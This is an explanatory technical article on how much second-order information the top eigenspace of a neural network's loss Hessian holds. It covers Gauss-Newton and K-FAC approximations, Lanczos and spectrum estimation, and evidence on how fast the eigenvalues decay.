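# How much useful second-order information lies in the top eigenspace of a neural network's loss Hessian

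## The Hessian and the argument for its top eigenspace

The Hessian of a neural network is the matrix of second derivatives of its training loss with respect to its parameters. It describes how the loss curves around the current parameter values. Researchers use it to study training, design optimizers, prune networks, estimate how single training examples affect a model, and gauge how uncertain a model's predictions are. The full matrix is far too large to store for a network of practical size, so researchers often keep only the few directions in which the loss curves most sharply, whose span is called the top eigenspace. How much is lost by this approximation depends on the network and on the purpose.

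### Loss, gradient and Hessian

A neural network computes its output from an input and a long list θ of p adjustable numbers, called parameters. The training loss L(θ) is the average error over the training examples, and training means changing θ to reduce it.

The gradient g is the vector of the p first derivatives of L. Each entry is the rate at which the loss changes when one parameter changes and the others stay fixed. Since g points in the direction of steepest increase, gradient descent takes a small step in the opposite direction, replacing θ with θ − ηg, where η is the learning rate.

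The slope itself changes as the parameters move, and the Hessian H holds those rates of change. Its entry in row i and column j tells how fast the i-th entry of the gradient changes when parameter j moves. The order of the two derivatives makes no difference, so H is symmetric. Gradient and Hessian together give the second-order Taylor expansion, an estimate of the loss after a small move δ:

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

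Here gᵀδ is the sum of the products gᵢδᵢ and gives the slope along the move, while δᵀHδ is the sum of the products δᵢHᵢⱼδⱼ and gives the bending. "Second-order information" means whatever H adds to the gradient. The expansion is local. Grosse's lecture notes *Taylor Approximations* (2021) state that the error shrinks faster than the squared length of δ as δ goes to zero, but this does not specify how small a move has to be for the approximation to be accurate.

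### Eigenvectors as directions, eigenvalues as curvatures

The loss L(x, y) = ½(3x² + 2xy + 3y²) has only two parameters. Its gradient is (3x + y, x + 3y), and its Hessian has the rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) at every point. Multiplying this matrix by the vector (1, 1) gives (4, 4), which is 4 times the original vector. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (2, −2), which is 2 times the original. An eigenvector of a matrix is a nonzero vector whose product with the matrix is a multiple of itself, and the multiplying factor is its eigenvalue. The vector (1, 0) is not an eigenvector here, because its product with the matrix is (3, 1), which is not a multiple of (1, 0).

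Each stretch factor is the curvature of the loss along its eigenvector. Curvature is the second derivative of the loss along a direction, and for a direction d of length one it equals dᵀHd. If d is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, then Hd = λd, so the curvature is λ. *Debiasing Mini-Batch Quadratics for Applications in Deep Learning* (Tatzel, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2024) also derives this. The example loss therefore has curvature 4 along the diagonal (1, 1) and curvature 2 along the other diagonal. One unit away from the minimum at the origin, the loss has risen by 2 on the first diagonal and by 1 on the second.

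Every other direction is a mixture. A symmetric p × p matrix has p mutually perpendicular eigenvectors u₁, …, u_p of length one, and the curvature along any d of length one is

dᵀHd = λ₁(u₁ᵀd)² + … + λ_p(u_pᵀd)²

This is an average of the eigenvalues, weighted by how much of d lies along each eigenvector. The direction (1, 0) lies halfway between the two diagonals, so its curvature is 3. The loss curves downward along eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues and has no second-order curvature along those with zero eigenvalues. According to Grosse, networks in training usually have some large positive eigenvalues, some small ones of either sign and a great many zeros. Large negative eigenvalues disappear early because the optimizer descends quickly along their eigenvectors.

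Eigenvalues also determine how fast gradient descent converges. Le Cun, Kanter and Solla showed in *Second Order Properties of Error Surfaces* (1990) that, for a quadratic loss, each step multiplies the remaining distance along an eigenvector by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the eigenvalue. In the example, a learning rate of ¼ removes the (1, 1) component in one step and halves the (1, −1) component. Any rate above ½ makes the (1, 1) component grow without limit. The direction of largest curvature therefore limits the learning rate for all the others, which gave early researchers a practical reason to look for it.

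### What fits in memory

The Hessian of a network with a billion parameters has 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 10¹⁸ entries. Nearly half are redundant because the matrix is symmetric, but storing the rest at four bytes each takes about two exabytes, compared with four gigabytes for the parameters. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, still describes exact computation as prohibitively difficult for full-scale networks.

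The product of H with one chosen vector is cheap by comparison, about the cost of a few gradients, and from such products an algorithm can extract the leading eigenvectors without ever forming H. Storing k of them takes k × p numbers. Fernandez, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Parameter Magnitudes and Hessian Eigenspaces at Scale using Sketched Methods*, computed more than 1,000 eigenvectors for networks with over ten million parameters. The eigenvectors and their eigenvalues yield the rank-k truncation of H:

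H_k = λ₁u₁u₁ᵀ + … + λ_k u_k u_kᵀ

The top eigenspace is the span of u₁, …, u_k, the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, and the bulk is everything perpendicular to it. In the two-parameter example with k = 1, the top eigenspace is the line through (1, 1), and H₁ has the rows (2, 2) and (2, 2). H₁ gives zero curvature along (1, −1), where the true curvature is 2.

### The argument and its origin

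The study of these eigenvalues began with very small models. In 1990 Le Cun and colleagues derived the whole spectrum for a single linear unit and found a continuous band of eigenvalues, plus one isolated large eigenvalue when the inputs had a nonzero mean. Two years later LeCun, Simard and Pearlmutter, in *Automatic Learning Rate Maximization by On-Line Estimation of the Hessian's Eigenvectors*, estimated leading eigenvectors without forming H, which they considered often too large to store even at several thousand parameters. They also proposed an update that divides the gradient's component along each leading eigenvector by the matching eigenvalue and uses one shared step size for the rest of the gradient. Le Cun, Bottou and colleagues, in *Efficient Backprop* (1998), judged most classical second-order methods impractical for large networks. Sagun, Bottou and LeCun, in *Eigenvalues of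 the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2016), computed exact Hessians of small trained networks and found nearly all eigenvalues close to zero and a few large ones that depended on the data. They suggested separate methods for the top directions. In a follow-up, *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (2017), Sagun, Evci and colleagues asked whether it is enough to know the large eigenvalues and their eigenvectors. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer, in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018), observed that the gradient soon moves into the top eigenspace and suggested a second-order update that acts only there.

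That last suggestion goes further than the one from 1992, which gave the top directions special treatment but still moved along the others. The case for leaving the others out has three premises, and Tatzel and colleagues give all of them, in compressed form, as grounds for studying the high-curvature directions:

1. The eigenvalues of H fall quickly: a few are large and almost all the rest are close to zero.
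2. Of all matrices of rank k or less, H_k is the closest to H in Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.
3. The gradient lies mostly in the top eigenspace.

The conclusion is that the top eigenspace holds most of the useful second-order information, so that H_k can stand in for H.

The second premise is the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, which holds for every Hessian as long as "largest" means largest in absolute value. An eigenvalue of −5 therefore enters the truncation before one of 4. But the best approximation of a given rank can still be poor. If both eigenvalues of a 2 × 2 Hessian are equal, the best rank-1 approximation misses half of the squared Frobenius norm. The error is small only if the eigenvalues decay quickly. Whether they do has to be measured, as does the position of the gradient, and the results may differ between networks. Fernandez and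 colleagues, who restate much of the argument, caution that the observed patterns might depend on the choice of optimizer and model.

The third premise links the matrix to training, and Gur-Ari and colleagues make the link with a short calculation. To first order, a gradient step changes the loss by −η‖g‖², where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. Let g_top be the part of g inside the top eigenspace. A step along g_top alone changes the loss by −η‖g_top‖², so the share of the decrease that survives is

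f_top = ‖g_top‖² / ‖g‖²

If this gradient fraction is 0.9, the restricted step keeps nine tenths of the drop in loss, provided the linear approximation is valid, a condition Gur-Ari and colleagues state. Suppose the gradient lies along one eigenvector with eigenvalue λ. Adding the second-order term turns the change in loss into −η‖g‖²(1 − ηλ/2), which shrinks to zero as η approaches 2/λ. Since λ is largest in the top eigenspace, the linear estimate breaks down there first. They also note that training with g_top could alter the spectrum over time, which a single-step calculation cannot rule out.

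### Four meanings of "useful"

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion depends on what "useful" means. People use the Hessian for at least four purposes, and each needs its own test. The two-parameter example with k = 1 is enough to distinguish them.

The simplest test of H_k is how close it is to H as a matrix. In the example, H − H₁ has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and a Frobenius norm of 2, while H has a norm of √20, about 4.5. The truncation therefore keeps 16/20, or 80%, of the squared norm. This test compares norms and doesn't involve the gradient or any particular step through parameter space.

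A user may instead want to predict how the loss changes under a given move. Pruning, for example, sets a group of weights to zero, and the pruning method picks the direction of this move without regard to the gradient's direction. Starting from the minimum of the example, H₁ predicts the rise along (1, 1) exactly, but for a unit step along (1, −1) it predicts no rise when the true rise is 1. Because the accuracy of H₁ depends on the move, the test must compare predicted and actual changes in loss for the moves that the application will make.

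Choosing an update that lowers the loss is a different problem, because the usefulness of the top eigenspace depends on the optimizer's position. At (1, 1) the gradient is (4, 4), which lies wholly in the top eigenspace, so confining the update to that space loses nothing. At (1, −1) the gradient is (2, −2), which lies wholly in the bulk, so the confined update is zero. *Quasi-Newton's method in the class gradient defined high-curvature subspace* (2020) makes a milder proposal, similar to the one from 1992. It argues that, because the largest eigenvalue limits the learning rate, only the high-curvature directions need preconditioning (rescaling the gradient by curvature) if there are few of them. The optimizer still moves in the bulk, so evidence for this proposal is not evidence for confining updates to the top eigenspace. Testing either one requires training with the modified update and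 tracking the loss over many steps.

Many methods use the inverse of H. Setting the derivative of the Taylor expansion to zero gives g + Hδ = 0. The solution, δ = −H⁻¹g, is the Newton step, which reaches the minimum of a quadratic bowl in one step. Influence estimates, which predict how a trained model would change if one training example counted for more or less, also multiply a gradient by H⁻¹. The Laplace approximation models uncertainty about the parameters as a Gaussian with covariance proportional to H⁻¹.

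H⁻¹ has the same eigenvectors as H, but its eigenvalues are 1/λ, so inversion reverses the directions' order of importance. In the example, the eigenvalues of H⁻¹ are ¼ along the direction that H₁ keeps and ½ along the one it drops. H₁ has no inverse because one of its eigenvalues is zero, so the user must choose a value for the dropped direction. Inverting only within the top eigenspace, as in the update that Gur-Ari and colleagues suggested, sets this value to 0. Damping, which adds a positive number γ to every eigenvalue before inverting, sets it to 1/γ, or 10 for γ = 0.1, and neither value is close to the true ½.

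Tatzel and colleagues separately defend using the top eigenspace in the Laplace approximation. They argue that large curvature means low variance, so these directions capture what is known about the parameters. That is a fair reason to approximate them accurately, but the most uncertain directions are then in the bulk, and whether those matter depends on how strongly the model's predictions respond to changes along them. An approximation is useful for inversion if its product H⁻¹v is close to the true one for the vectors v that the application supplies.

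## Computing the top eigenvectors

Researchers often replace H with a related matrix before computing eigenvectors, either to remove negative eigenvalues or to treat each layer separately. Each replacement has its own top eigenspace, so researchers need to choose the matrix before choosing an algorithm.

### The Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix

For each training example, the network turns the parameters into a vector of outputs f, and a loss function c turns those outputs into a number. With one parameter and one output, the chain rule gives c′f′ as the first derivative of the loss. Differentiating again gives

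c″(f′)² + c′f″

The first term contains the curvature of the loss function, and the second contains the curvature of the network. With many parameters and outputs and N examples, the same calculation gives

H = G + R

G = (1/N) Σₙ JₙᵀCₙJₙ

R = (1/N) Σₙ Σₖ rₙₖ ∇²fₙₖ

Jₙ holds the first derivatives of the outputs on example n with respect to the parameters, and Cₙ is the Hessian of the loss function with respect to the outputs. The number rₙₖ is the derivative of the loss with respect to output k, and ∇²fₙₖ is the Hessian of that output with respect to the parameters. G is the Gauss-Newton matrix. Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* that G is the exact Hessian of the loss after a linear approximation replaces the network. The usual losses are convex in the outputs, so G has no negative eigenvalues.

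Dangel and colleagues illustrate the difference between H and G with the Rosenbrock function, a standard test problem for optimizers. One version is (1 − x)² + 10(y − x²)², the sum of squares of two outputs, 1 − x and √10(y − x²). R has a single nonzero entry, −40(y − x²), in the top left corner. At the point (0, 1), H is diagonal with entries −38 and 20, while G is diagonal with entries 2 and 20. The eigenvector with the largest absolute eigenvalue therefore points along x for H and along y for G. On the curve y = x², the second output is zero, so H and G are equal.

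*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec et al., 2025) gives two conditions, either of which makes R small. The first is that the output derivatives rₙₖ are close to zero on every example. Reaching a minimum of the loss doesn't guarantee this, because the gradient there is zero only on average. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, rₙₖ is the predicted probability for each wrong answer and the predicted probability minus 1 for the correct one. Most next words can't be predicted with certainty, so a language model's rₙₖ stay away from zero, and R shrinks only as far as the errors cancel across examples. The second condition is that the network is nearly linear in its parameters, as very wide networks can be with suitable initialization and small learning rates.

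In networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, R is zero within each layer but not necessarily between layers. For example, the second derivatives of the output w₂·ReLU(w₁x) in w₁ alone and in w₂ alone are zero, but its mixed derivative is x whenever the unit is active.

Dropping R removes all negative curvature. How much this matters depends partly on how the parameters are scaled. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) compared the Hessian with G on a 150-million-parameter language model and found that their largest eigenvalues agreed at every batch size tested. They then rescaled both matrices to match Adam, an optimizer that divides each gradient entry by a running estimate of its size. After rescaling, the Hessian's negative eigenvalues were as large in magnitude as its positive ones at a batch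 size of 64, and much larger at 1,024. G therefore misses some of the strongest curvature in the rescaled problem.

### Fisher matrices, layer blocks and K-FAC

The Fisher matrix is the average of ggᵀ over single-example gradients g, with labels drawn from the model's predicted probabilities. For square loss and cross-entropy it equals G, up to the scaling of the loss. Many implementations use the training labels instead, which gives the empirical Fisher matrix, and this generally differs from G. With one output, one example and square loss ½r², G is JᵀJ but the empirical Fisher is r²JᵀJ, which vanishes as the fit becomes perfect even though G does not. With many examples, the empirical Fisher weights badly fitted examples more heavily, which can also turn its top eigenvectors away from those of G.

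A further simplification keeps only the square blocks of G that belong to single layers and sets the curvature between layers to zero. Even one block may be too large: a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights and a block of 10¹² entries. K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, compresses it further. On one example, the gradient for the layer's weights is the product of the layer's input vector a and the vector s of loss derivatives at its output. The exact block of the Fisher matrix is therefore the average of aaᵀ ⊗ ssᵀ, where the Kronecker product A ⊗ S replaces each entry of A with that entry times the whole matrix S. K-FAC replaces the average of the products with the product of the averages:

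block ≈ (average of aaᵀ) ⊗ (average of ssᵀ)

The two factors have two million entries in total. The formula is exact if a and s are independent, but otherwise it leaves out any link between large inputs and large errors. Each eigenvalue of the product is an eigenvalue of one factor times an eigenvalue of the other. EK-FAC, a variant, keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but replaces these eigenvalues with the mean squared gradient along each eigenvector. Unlike H_k, both K-FAC and EK-FAC can assign some curvature to the bulk.

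Hong and colleagues measured the error from each simplification on a small network of depth 8 and width 16, trained on images of handwritten digits. They multiplied training gradients by each approximate inverse and then by H, and measured how far the results were from the original gradients. The table shows how much of K-FAC's total error comes from each simplification.

| Simplification | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
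|---|---|---|---|
| H to G | 3.5% | 2.6% | 0.04% |
| G to its layer blocks | 6.7% | 12.6% | 8.3% |
| Layer blocks to EK-FAC | 29.6% | 26.8% | 50.7% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60.2% | 58.1% | 41.0% |

Most of the error came from the Kronecker form. Replacing H with G contributed little, and almost nothing once training had nearly converged. These shares may differ in large networks, because the share from dropping cross-layer curvature rose with depth, from 6.6% at depth 1 to 12.6% at depth 8.

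### Multiplying by H without forming it

There are two common ways to compute the product of H with a chosen vector v. The exact method, which Nilsen, Munthe-Kaas and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Computation of Hessian Matrices in TensorFlow*, attribute to Pearlmutter, treats v as a constant and differentiates twice:

Hv = ∇(gᵀv)

In the two-parameter example from the previous section, the gradient is (3x + y, x + 3y). For v = (1, 0), the dot product gᵀv is 3x + y, and its gradient is (3, 1), the first column of H. In a real network, automatic differentiation computes g, takes the dot product and differentiates the result. According to the software guide *Why HVP, not full H*, this takes about one more backward pass than computing the gradient alone. Multiplying v by J, then by C, then by Jᵀ gives the product Gv, also without forming the matrix.

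The second differentiation fails in a common setup for large models, Fully Sharded Data Parallelism, which splits the parameters across devices. The communication between devices is not part of the record that automatic differentiation needs. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, therefore used central differences:

Hv ≈ [g(θ + εv) − g(θ − εv)] / 2ε

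This takes two ordinary gradients, which the sharded software computes correctly, but the user has to choose the step size ε.

### Lanczos iteration

Multiplying a random vector by H again and again turns it toward the eigenvector with the largest absolute eigenvalue, because each multiplication stretches that component most. Lanczos iteration uses all the intermediate vectors as well as the last one. It starts from a random vector q₁ of length one, and its j-th step is as follows:

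1. Compute z = Hq_j.
2. Record α_j = q_jᵀz, the curvature along q_j.
3. Subtract α_j q_j from z and, after the first step, also β_{j−1} q_{j−1}.
4. Record the length β_j of what remains, and divide by it to get q_{j+1}.

Subtracting two components is enough because H is symmetric. In exact arithmetic, Hq_j is already perpendicular to all the earlier vectors.

After m steps, the α_j form the diagonal of a small m × m matrix T, and the β_j fill the positions directly above and below it. An ordinary eigenvalue routine can compute all the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of T. The eigenvalues, known as Ritz values, approximate eigenvalues of H. If y is an eigenvector of T, then y₁q₁ + … + y_m q_m approximates an eigenvector of H.

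Suppose H is diagonal with entries 10, 1 and 0, and q₁ has equal components along the three axes. After two matrix-vector products, the Ritz values are about 9.95 and 0.45. The first nearly equals the large, isolated eigenvalue 10, while the second is a single estimate for both 1 and 0.

The iteration approaches both ends of the spectrum, so large negative eigenvalues also appear early, but software may leave them out. For example, Nilsen and colleagues' code selects the algebraically largest eigenvalues, whereas H_k uses those largest in absolute value.

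Fernandez and colleagues computed their thousand-plus eigenvectors by sketching instead. Sketching multiplies H by many random vectors, builds a basis from the results and solves a small eigenvalue problem in that basis. These products can run in parallel, unlike those in Lanczos, where each product depends on the one before.

### Estimating the whole spectrum

T can also be used to estimate how many eigenvalues lie near each Ritz value. Each Ritz value has a weight, equal to the squared first entry of the corresponding unit eigenvector of T, and the weights sum to 1. In the three-dimensional example, the weights are 0.34 at 9.95 and 0.66 at 0.45. Multiplying them by 3, the size of the matrix, correctly gives about one eigenvalue near 9.95 and about two near 0.45.

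This works because q₁ had equal components along all the eigenvectors. A random starting vector has the same expected squared component, 1/p, along every eigenvector, so each weight times p estimates the number of eigenvalues that its Ritz value represents. This method is called stochastic Lanczos quadrature, and users can average its estimates over several starting vectors. Starting from the gradient instead shows how the gradient's squared length is spread over the spectrum.

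Meterez and colleagues found that one random start was enough for their language model and that the number of steps mattered more. As a rule of thumb, they expect m steps to resolve eigenvalues down to about the largest one divided by m². Their runs of 1,200 steps would therefore reach eigenvalues about 1.4 million times smaller than the largest. A run of 10 steps would reach only those about 100 times smaller, which may be enough for a few large eigenvalues but would resolve little of the bulk. They saw wider error bands for H than for G, which they attribute to the steps used on the negative end of the spectrum.

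With central differences, m steps from each of s starting vectors take 2sm gradient passes over the chosen data, so 10 steps from one vector take 20 passes and 1,200 steps take 2,400. In Granziol and Juarev's timings, the remaining arithmetic added less than 2% to the running time. One Hessian-vector product for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen language model took them about 22 seconds on eight GPUs, so 100 steps would take about 37 minutes at that rate. A modest data sample may be enough, since Meterez and colleagues saw no significant change in the spectrum between 10 million and 100 million tokens (word pieces).

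### Step size and storage

Central differences have two sources of error. The loss is not exactly quadratic, which adds an error proportional to ε². Rounding errors in the two gradients also don't cancel, and dividing by 2ε magnifies them as ε shrinks. Granziol and Juarev balanced the two errors and predicted a best step size between 10⁻³ and 10⁻² for 32-bit floating point.

Steps smaller than predicted worked better in their experiment on Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters. Outlier eigenvalues, meaning those clearly separated from the mass of small ones, appeared for ε between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. At 10⁻⁵ and at 10⁻² they vanished, and the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. The prediction assumes that the gradient and the relevant higher derivatives of the loss have similar sizes. By the same formula, a best step of 3 × 10⁻⁴ would mean that the higher derivatives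 are more than 4,000 times larger than the gradient.

Rounding of the parameters may explain part of the failure at 10⁻⁵. A unit vector with 160 million entries has a typical entry of 8 × 10⁻⁵, so a step of 10⁻⁵ moves a typical weight by 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. Neighbouring float32 numbers near 0.02 are about 2 × 10⁻⁹ apart, so most such moves would round to no change. A smooth spectrum without outliers can therefore be an artefact of the step size. Repeating the run with ε ten times larger and ten times smaller is a simple check.

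The two groups also disagree about how precisely to store the Lanczos vectors. Granziol and Juarev saw little difference between float32 and bfloat16, a 16-bit format, while Meterez and colleagues lost accuracy with fp16, another 16-bit format. Since bfloat16 has fewer significant digits than fp16, the format is unlikely to explain the disagreement. The number of steps and the purpose of the runs are more likely causes. Meterez and colleagues ran 1,200 steps to resolve the smallest eigenvalues they could, while by their account, earlier runs on large language models, including those of Granziol and Juarev, stopped after 10 to 20.

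### Spurious duplicate eigenvalues

Rounding errors make the Lanczos vectors gradually lose orthogonality. *A simple stability analysis of the Lanczos algorithm in finite precision arithmetic* (Chen, 2026) gives a new proof of Paige's classical result that this loss accompanies the convergence of a Ritz value to a true eigenvalue. Once the iteration has captured an eigenvector, later vectors should have no component along it. Rounding leaves a tiny one, and further multiplications by H amplify it until the iteration converges to the same eigenvector again. T then has two or more eigenvalues near a single eigenvalue of H, and the extra ones are called ghosts.

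Ghost eigenvalues do little harm to the estimated density. Following Greenbaum's work, Chen shows that the computed T is the one exact arithmetic would give for a nearby problem whose eigenvalues are close to those of H. *Analysis of stochastic Lanczos quadrature for spectrum approximation* (2021) notes that ghosts waste iterations but that the density estimate still seems to converge.

Duplicate Ritz values are more harmful to a truncation. If three of the ten largest are copies of one eigenvalue, the supposed ten-dimensional eigenspace has only eight dimensions, and a matrix rebuilt from all ten would give that eigenvalue's direction three times its true curvature.

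The surest way to keep the iteration accurate is to make each new vector perpendicular to all the earlier ones, which requires storing them. Meterez and colleagues did this because the iteration otherwise lost accuracy after about 100 steps at every numerical precision they tried. The vectors for one checkpoint took up about 750 gigabytes, spread over 16 GPUs.

The physics paper *Full QCD with the Lüscher local bosonic action* describes a test by Cullum and Willoughby that needs only T. The user deletes the first row and column of T and computes the eigenvalues of the smaller matrix. An eigenvalue that occurs once in T and also in the smaller matrix is spurious. The first entry of its eigenvector is close to zero, so its weight in the density is too. Eigenvalues that occur several times in T are genuine, but *Study of Cullum's and Willoughby's Lanczos method for Wilson fermions* notes that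 the method can't recover how often they occur in the original matrix. If the approximate eigenvectors are available, the user can also compare them, since copies point in nearly the same direction. Checking that Hu is close to λu does not expose a copy, because each copy passes.

### Testing the layer-by-layer approximation

Hessian-vector products can also show whether curvature between layers is negligible. Granziol and Juarev drew a random vector v and computed Hv. For each transformer layer, they then set all entries of v outside that layer to zero and multiplied the resulting vector by H. If H had no curvature between layers, the two products would agree within that layer, with a relative error of 0 and a cosine similarity of 1.

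On a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model with 28 layers, the average relative error was 0.94 and the average cosine was 0.31. These figures look poor on their own and need a baseline. Each layer's part of Hv is a sum of 28 terms, one from that layer and 27 from the others. Suppose the terms all have length ℓ and are perpendicular, as random high-dimensional vectors nearly are. The full sum then has length ℓ√28, and omitting the other layers' 27 terms leaves an error of length ℓ√27. The relative error is therefore √(27/28), about 0.98, and the cosine is 1/√28, about 0.19.

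The Qwen result is somewhat better than this baseline. A cosine of 0.31 means that the layer's own term supplies about a tenth of the product's squared length, compared with 1/28 if all the terms were equally strong. That term's squared length is therefore about three times that of an average term from another layer. Individually, the links between layers are weaker than the curvature within a layer, but there are 27 of them, and together they dominate the product with a random vector.

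Granziol and Juarev also tested a fine-tuned 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek code model and found an average error of 1.21 and an average cosine of 0.004, compared with a baseline of 0.98 and 0.20 for a model with 24 layers. They attribute the result to strong coupling between layers, but coupling alone is an unlikely explanation. Reversing the sign of v inside one layer reverses that layer's own term and leaves the terms from other layers unchanged, so with a random v, the layer's own term should reinforce the others as often as it opposes them. An error above 1 requires it to oppose them, and here that would have to happen in most layers. Noise in the products could produce the same numbers, and it is more plausible because the absolute differences were about twenty times smaller than for Qwen.

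The Qwen result is thus the better evidence that a layer-by-layer approximation discards much of H. It is less direct evidence against K-FAC, which approximates G, because part of the curvature between layers may come from R. A truncation H_k, by contrast, retains the cross-layer curvature within the top eigenspace, because its eigenvectors can have nonzero entries in every layer.

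## Measuring how fast the eigenvalues fall

According to the first premise, a few eigenvalues of H are large and almost all the rest are close to zero. Two very different kinds of spectrum fit that description, and only one gives the user a natural choice of k.

### Gaps and power laws

Suppose ten eigenvalues lie between 5 and 10 and all the others are below 0.1. This spectrum has a gap, and any sensible rule would cut it after the tenth eigenvalue. In a power-law spectrum, the i-th largest eigenvalue is proportional to i⁻ˢ for some exponent s. With s = 1, the eigenvalues are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Doubling the rank halves the eigenvalue whether the rank is 10 or 10,000, so beyond the first few eigenvalues there is no obvious place to cut.

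A power-law spectrum and a spectrum with a gap look alike in an ordinary histogram. If 10,000 eigenvalues follow 1/i, where i is the rank, only ten are 0.1 or more and 9,900 are below 0.01, so the histogram shows a tall spike near zero and a few isolated bars to the right, just as it would if there were a gap. Plotting the logarithm of the eigenvalue against the logarithm of its rank distinguishes the two. A power law i^(−s) gives a straight line with slope −s, while a gap gives a sudden drop.

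A gap also keeps the top eigenspace stable. Adding off-diagonal entries of 0.01 to a diagonal matrix with eigenvalues 1 and 0.99 turns the top eigenvector by about 32 degrees. A different sample of training data might cause a small disturbance like this. If the second eigenvalue is 0.1 instead of 0.99, the same disturbance turns the top eigenvector by less than one degree. In the 1/i spectrum, neighbouring eigenvalues at rank 100 differ by about 1%, so a top eigenspace that ends there can change with the training sample.

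Researchers often conflate a spectrum that has a few large outliers with one that decays smoothly. Fernandez and colleagues describe the eigenvalues as a near-zero bulk and a few much larger ones. But when they choose an algorithm, they treat a smoothly decaying spectrum as likely and reject one standard method because it converges slowly when λ_k and λ_{k+1} are close.

### Exact spectra of small networks

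The early evidence for a gap comes from networks small enough to compute every eigenvalue. After the 2016 study by Sagun, Bottou and LeCun, Sagun and colleagues computed the full spectrum of a two-layer network with about 5,000 parameters, at random initialization and again after gradient descent. Nearly all the eigenvalues were at or near zero both times, so training is not needed to produce a large flat bulk.

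Their clearest gap appeared in an even simpler model, a single unit trained to distinguish two clusters of random points. With as many parameters as examples, one eigenvalue was 454, while the bulk lay below about 0.5. There was no such outlier when the data had only one cluster.

They then trained networks with two hidden layers of 30 units on 2 to 50 clusters, and counted the large eigenvalues by three rules. The first rule cuts at the largest difference between neighbouring eigenvalues, and the second cuts at the largest ratio. The third uses the bend, or "elbow", in the plot of eigenvalue against rank. This third rule gave no count for the networks with tanh units. The table shows the results for gradient descent.

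| Clusters | Parameters | ReLU: difference | ReLU: ratio | ReLU: elbow | tanh: difference | tanh: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,022 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 4,115 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 17 |
| 10 | 4,270 | 11 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| 20 | 4,580 | 4 | 21 | 21 | 3 | 4 |
| 50 | 5,510 | 50 | 51 | 49 | – | – |

With ReLU units, the three rules mostly agree to within two, and their counts are close to the number of clusters. A wide gap would produce this agreement. With tanh units, the rules disagree as soon as there are five clusters, and most counts are 2, 3 or 4. Such low counts are weak evidence of a gap, because the largest-difference and largest-ratio rules return a number for any spectrum. In the 1/i spectrum, for example, both place the gap right after the first eigenvalue. The counts also depended on the optimizer. When Sagun and colleagues trained the ReLU network on ten clusters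 with stochastic gradient descent, which uses a small batch of examples at each step, the three counts were 2, 14 and 15.

In a further experiment, Sagun and colleagues trained four networks, with 7,960 to 55,660 parameters, on the same 1,000 images of handwritten digits and again computed exact Hessians. Adding parameters enlarged the bulk in proportion but left the number of large eigenvalues about the same. These exact computations leave no doubt about the middle of the spectrum, an advantage over every later study. But even the largest of these networks has thousands of times fewer parameters than a small language model today.

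### Power laws in vision networks

Papyan (2018–2020) and Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019) applied stochastic Lanczos quadrature to much larger vision networks. Meterez and colleagues summarize this work as finding that the Hessians of trained classifiers tended to have a bulk of eigenvalues and a set of outliers, roughly one per class. Lanczos iteration finds such outliers well because it resolves the edges of a spectrum first. It is less reliable for the shape of the bulk below them, which early work often described only as "near zero".

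In *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure*, Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025) reported that the Hessian eigenvalues of well-trained convolutional networks and language models follow a power law, and described the earlier two-part picture as rough. Both descriptions can hold if the first few eigenvalues are outliers and the ones after them follow a power law. The eigenvalues just below the gap would then fall gradually, and might not be negligible for a user of H_k.

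Tang and colleagues also found that the power-law structure of a language model's Hessian predicts how well the model generalizes during training. Measures based on the largest eigenvalue (sharpness) often predict generalization for convolutional networks but were almost useless for language models. If this holds widely, at least some useful second-order information in language models lies in how the other eigenvalues fall rather than in the largest one. According to Granziol and Juarev, the models in Tang and colleagues' study had fewer than a billion parameters.

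A fitted exponent does not explain why a spectrum falls at that rate. Calvo (2026), in *Spectral Asymptotics of Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, splits the exponent into two parts, using the gradient of each layer. The gradient for a layer's weights is a matrix, and the singular value decomposition writes it as a sum of simple matrices σ_k u_k v_kᵀ, in order of decreasing strength σ_k. Each u_k v_kᵀ is a direction in which the layer's weights can move. Calvo measured the curvature h_k along these directions with exact Hessian-vector products and fitted two power laws:

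h_k ∝ σ_k^α

σ_k ∝ k^(−γ)

Substituting the second into the first gives h_k ∝ k^(−αγ), so the decay exponent is s = αγ. The alignment exponent α describes how curvature grows with gradient strength, and γ describes how fast the gradient's singular values fall. In the first layer of ResNet-18, a convolutional network for images, α was 1.80 and γ was 1.73. Their product is 3.12 after rounding, while fitting s directly gave 3.17. Across 93 layers from five combinations of architecture and dataset, the median error was about 2%.

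The close match is less informative than it looks, because the formula follows from algebra whenever both fits are good. Calvo acknowledges this and argues that the real finding is how well the local fits hold. But a power law often did not describe the gradient's singular values best. In 21 of 24 layers of networks trained on the CIFAR images, a curve that bends on the log-log plot scored better on a standard criterion for comparing fits. In a ResNet-50 trained on a smaller version of ImageNet, the power law did not score best in any of the 54 layers. The exponent γ is therefore an average slope over the 20 to 100 strongest directions, and extrapolating it further down the spectrum would be risky.

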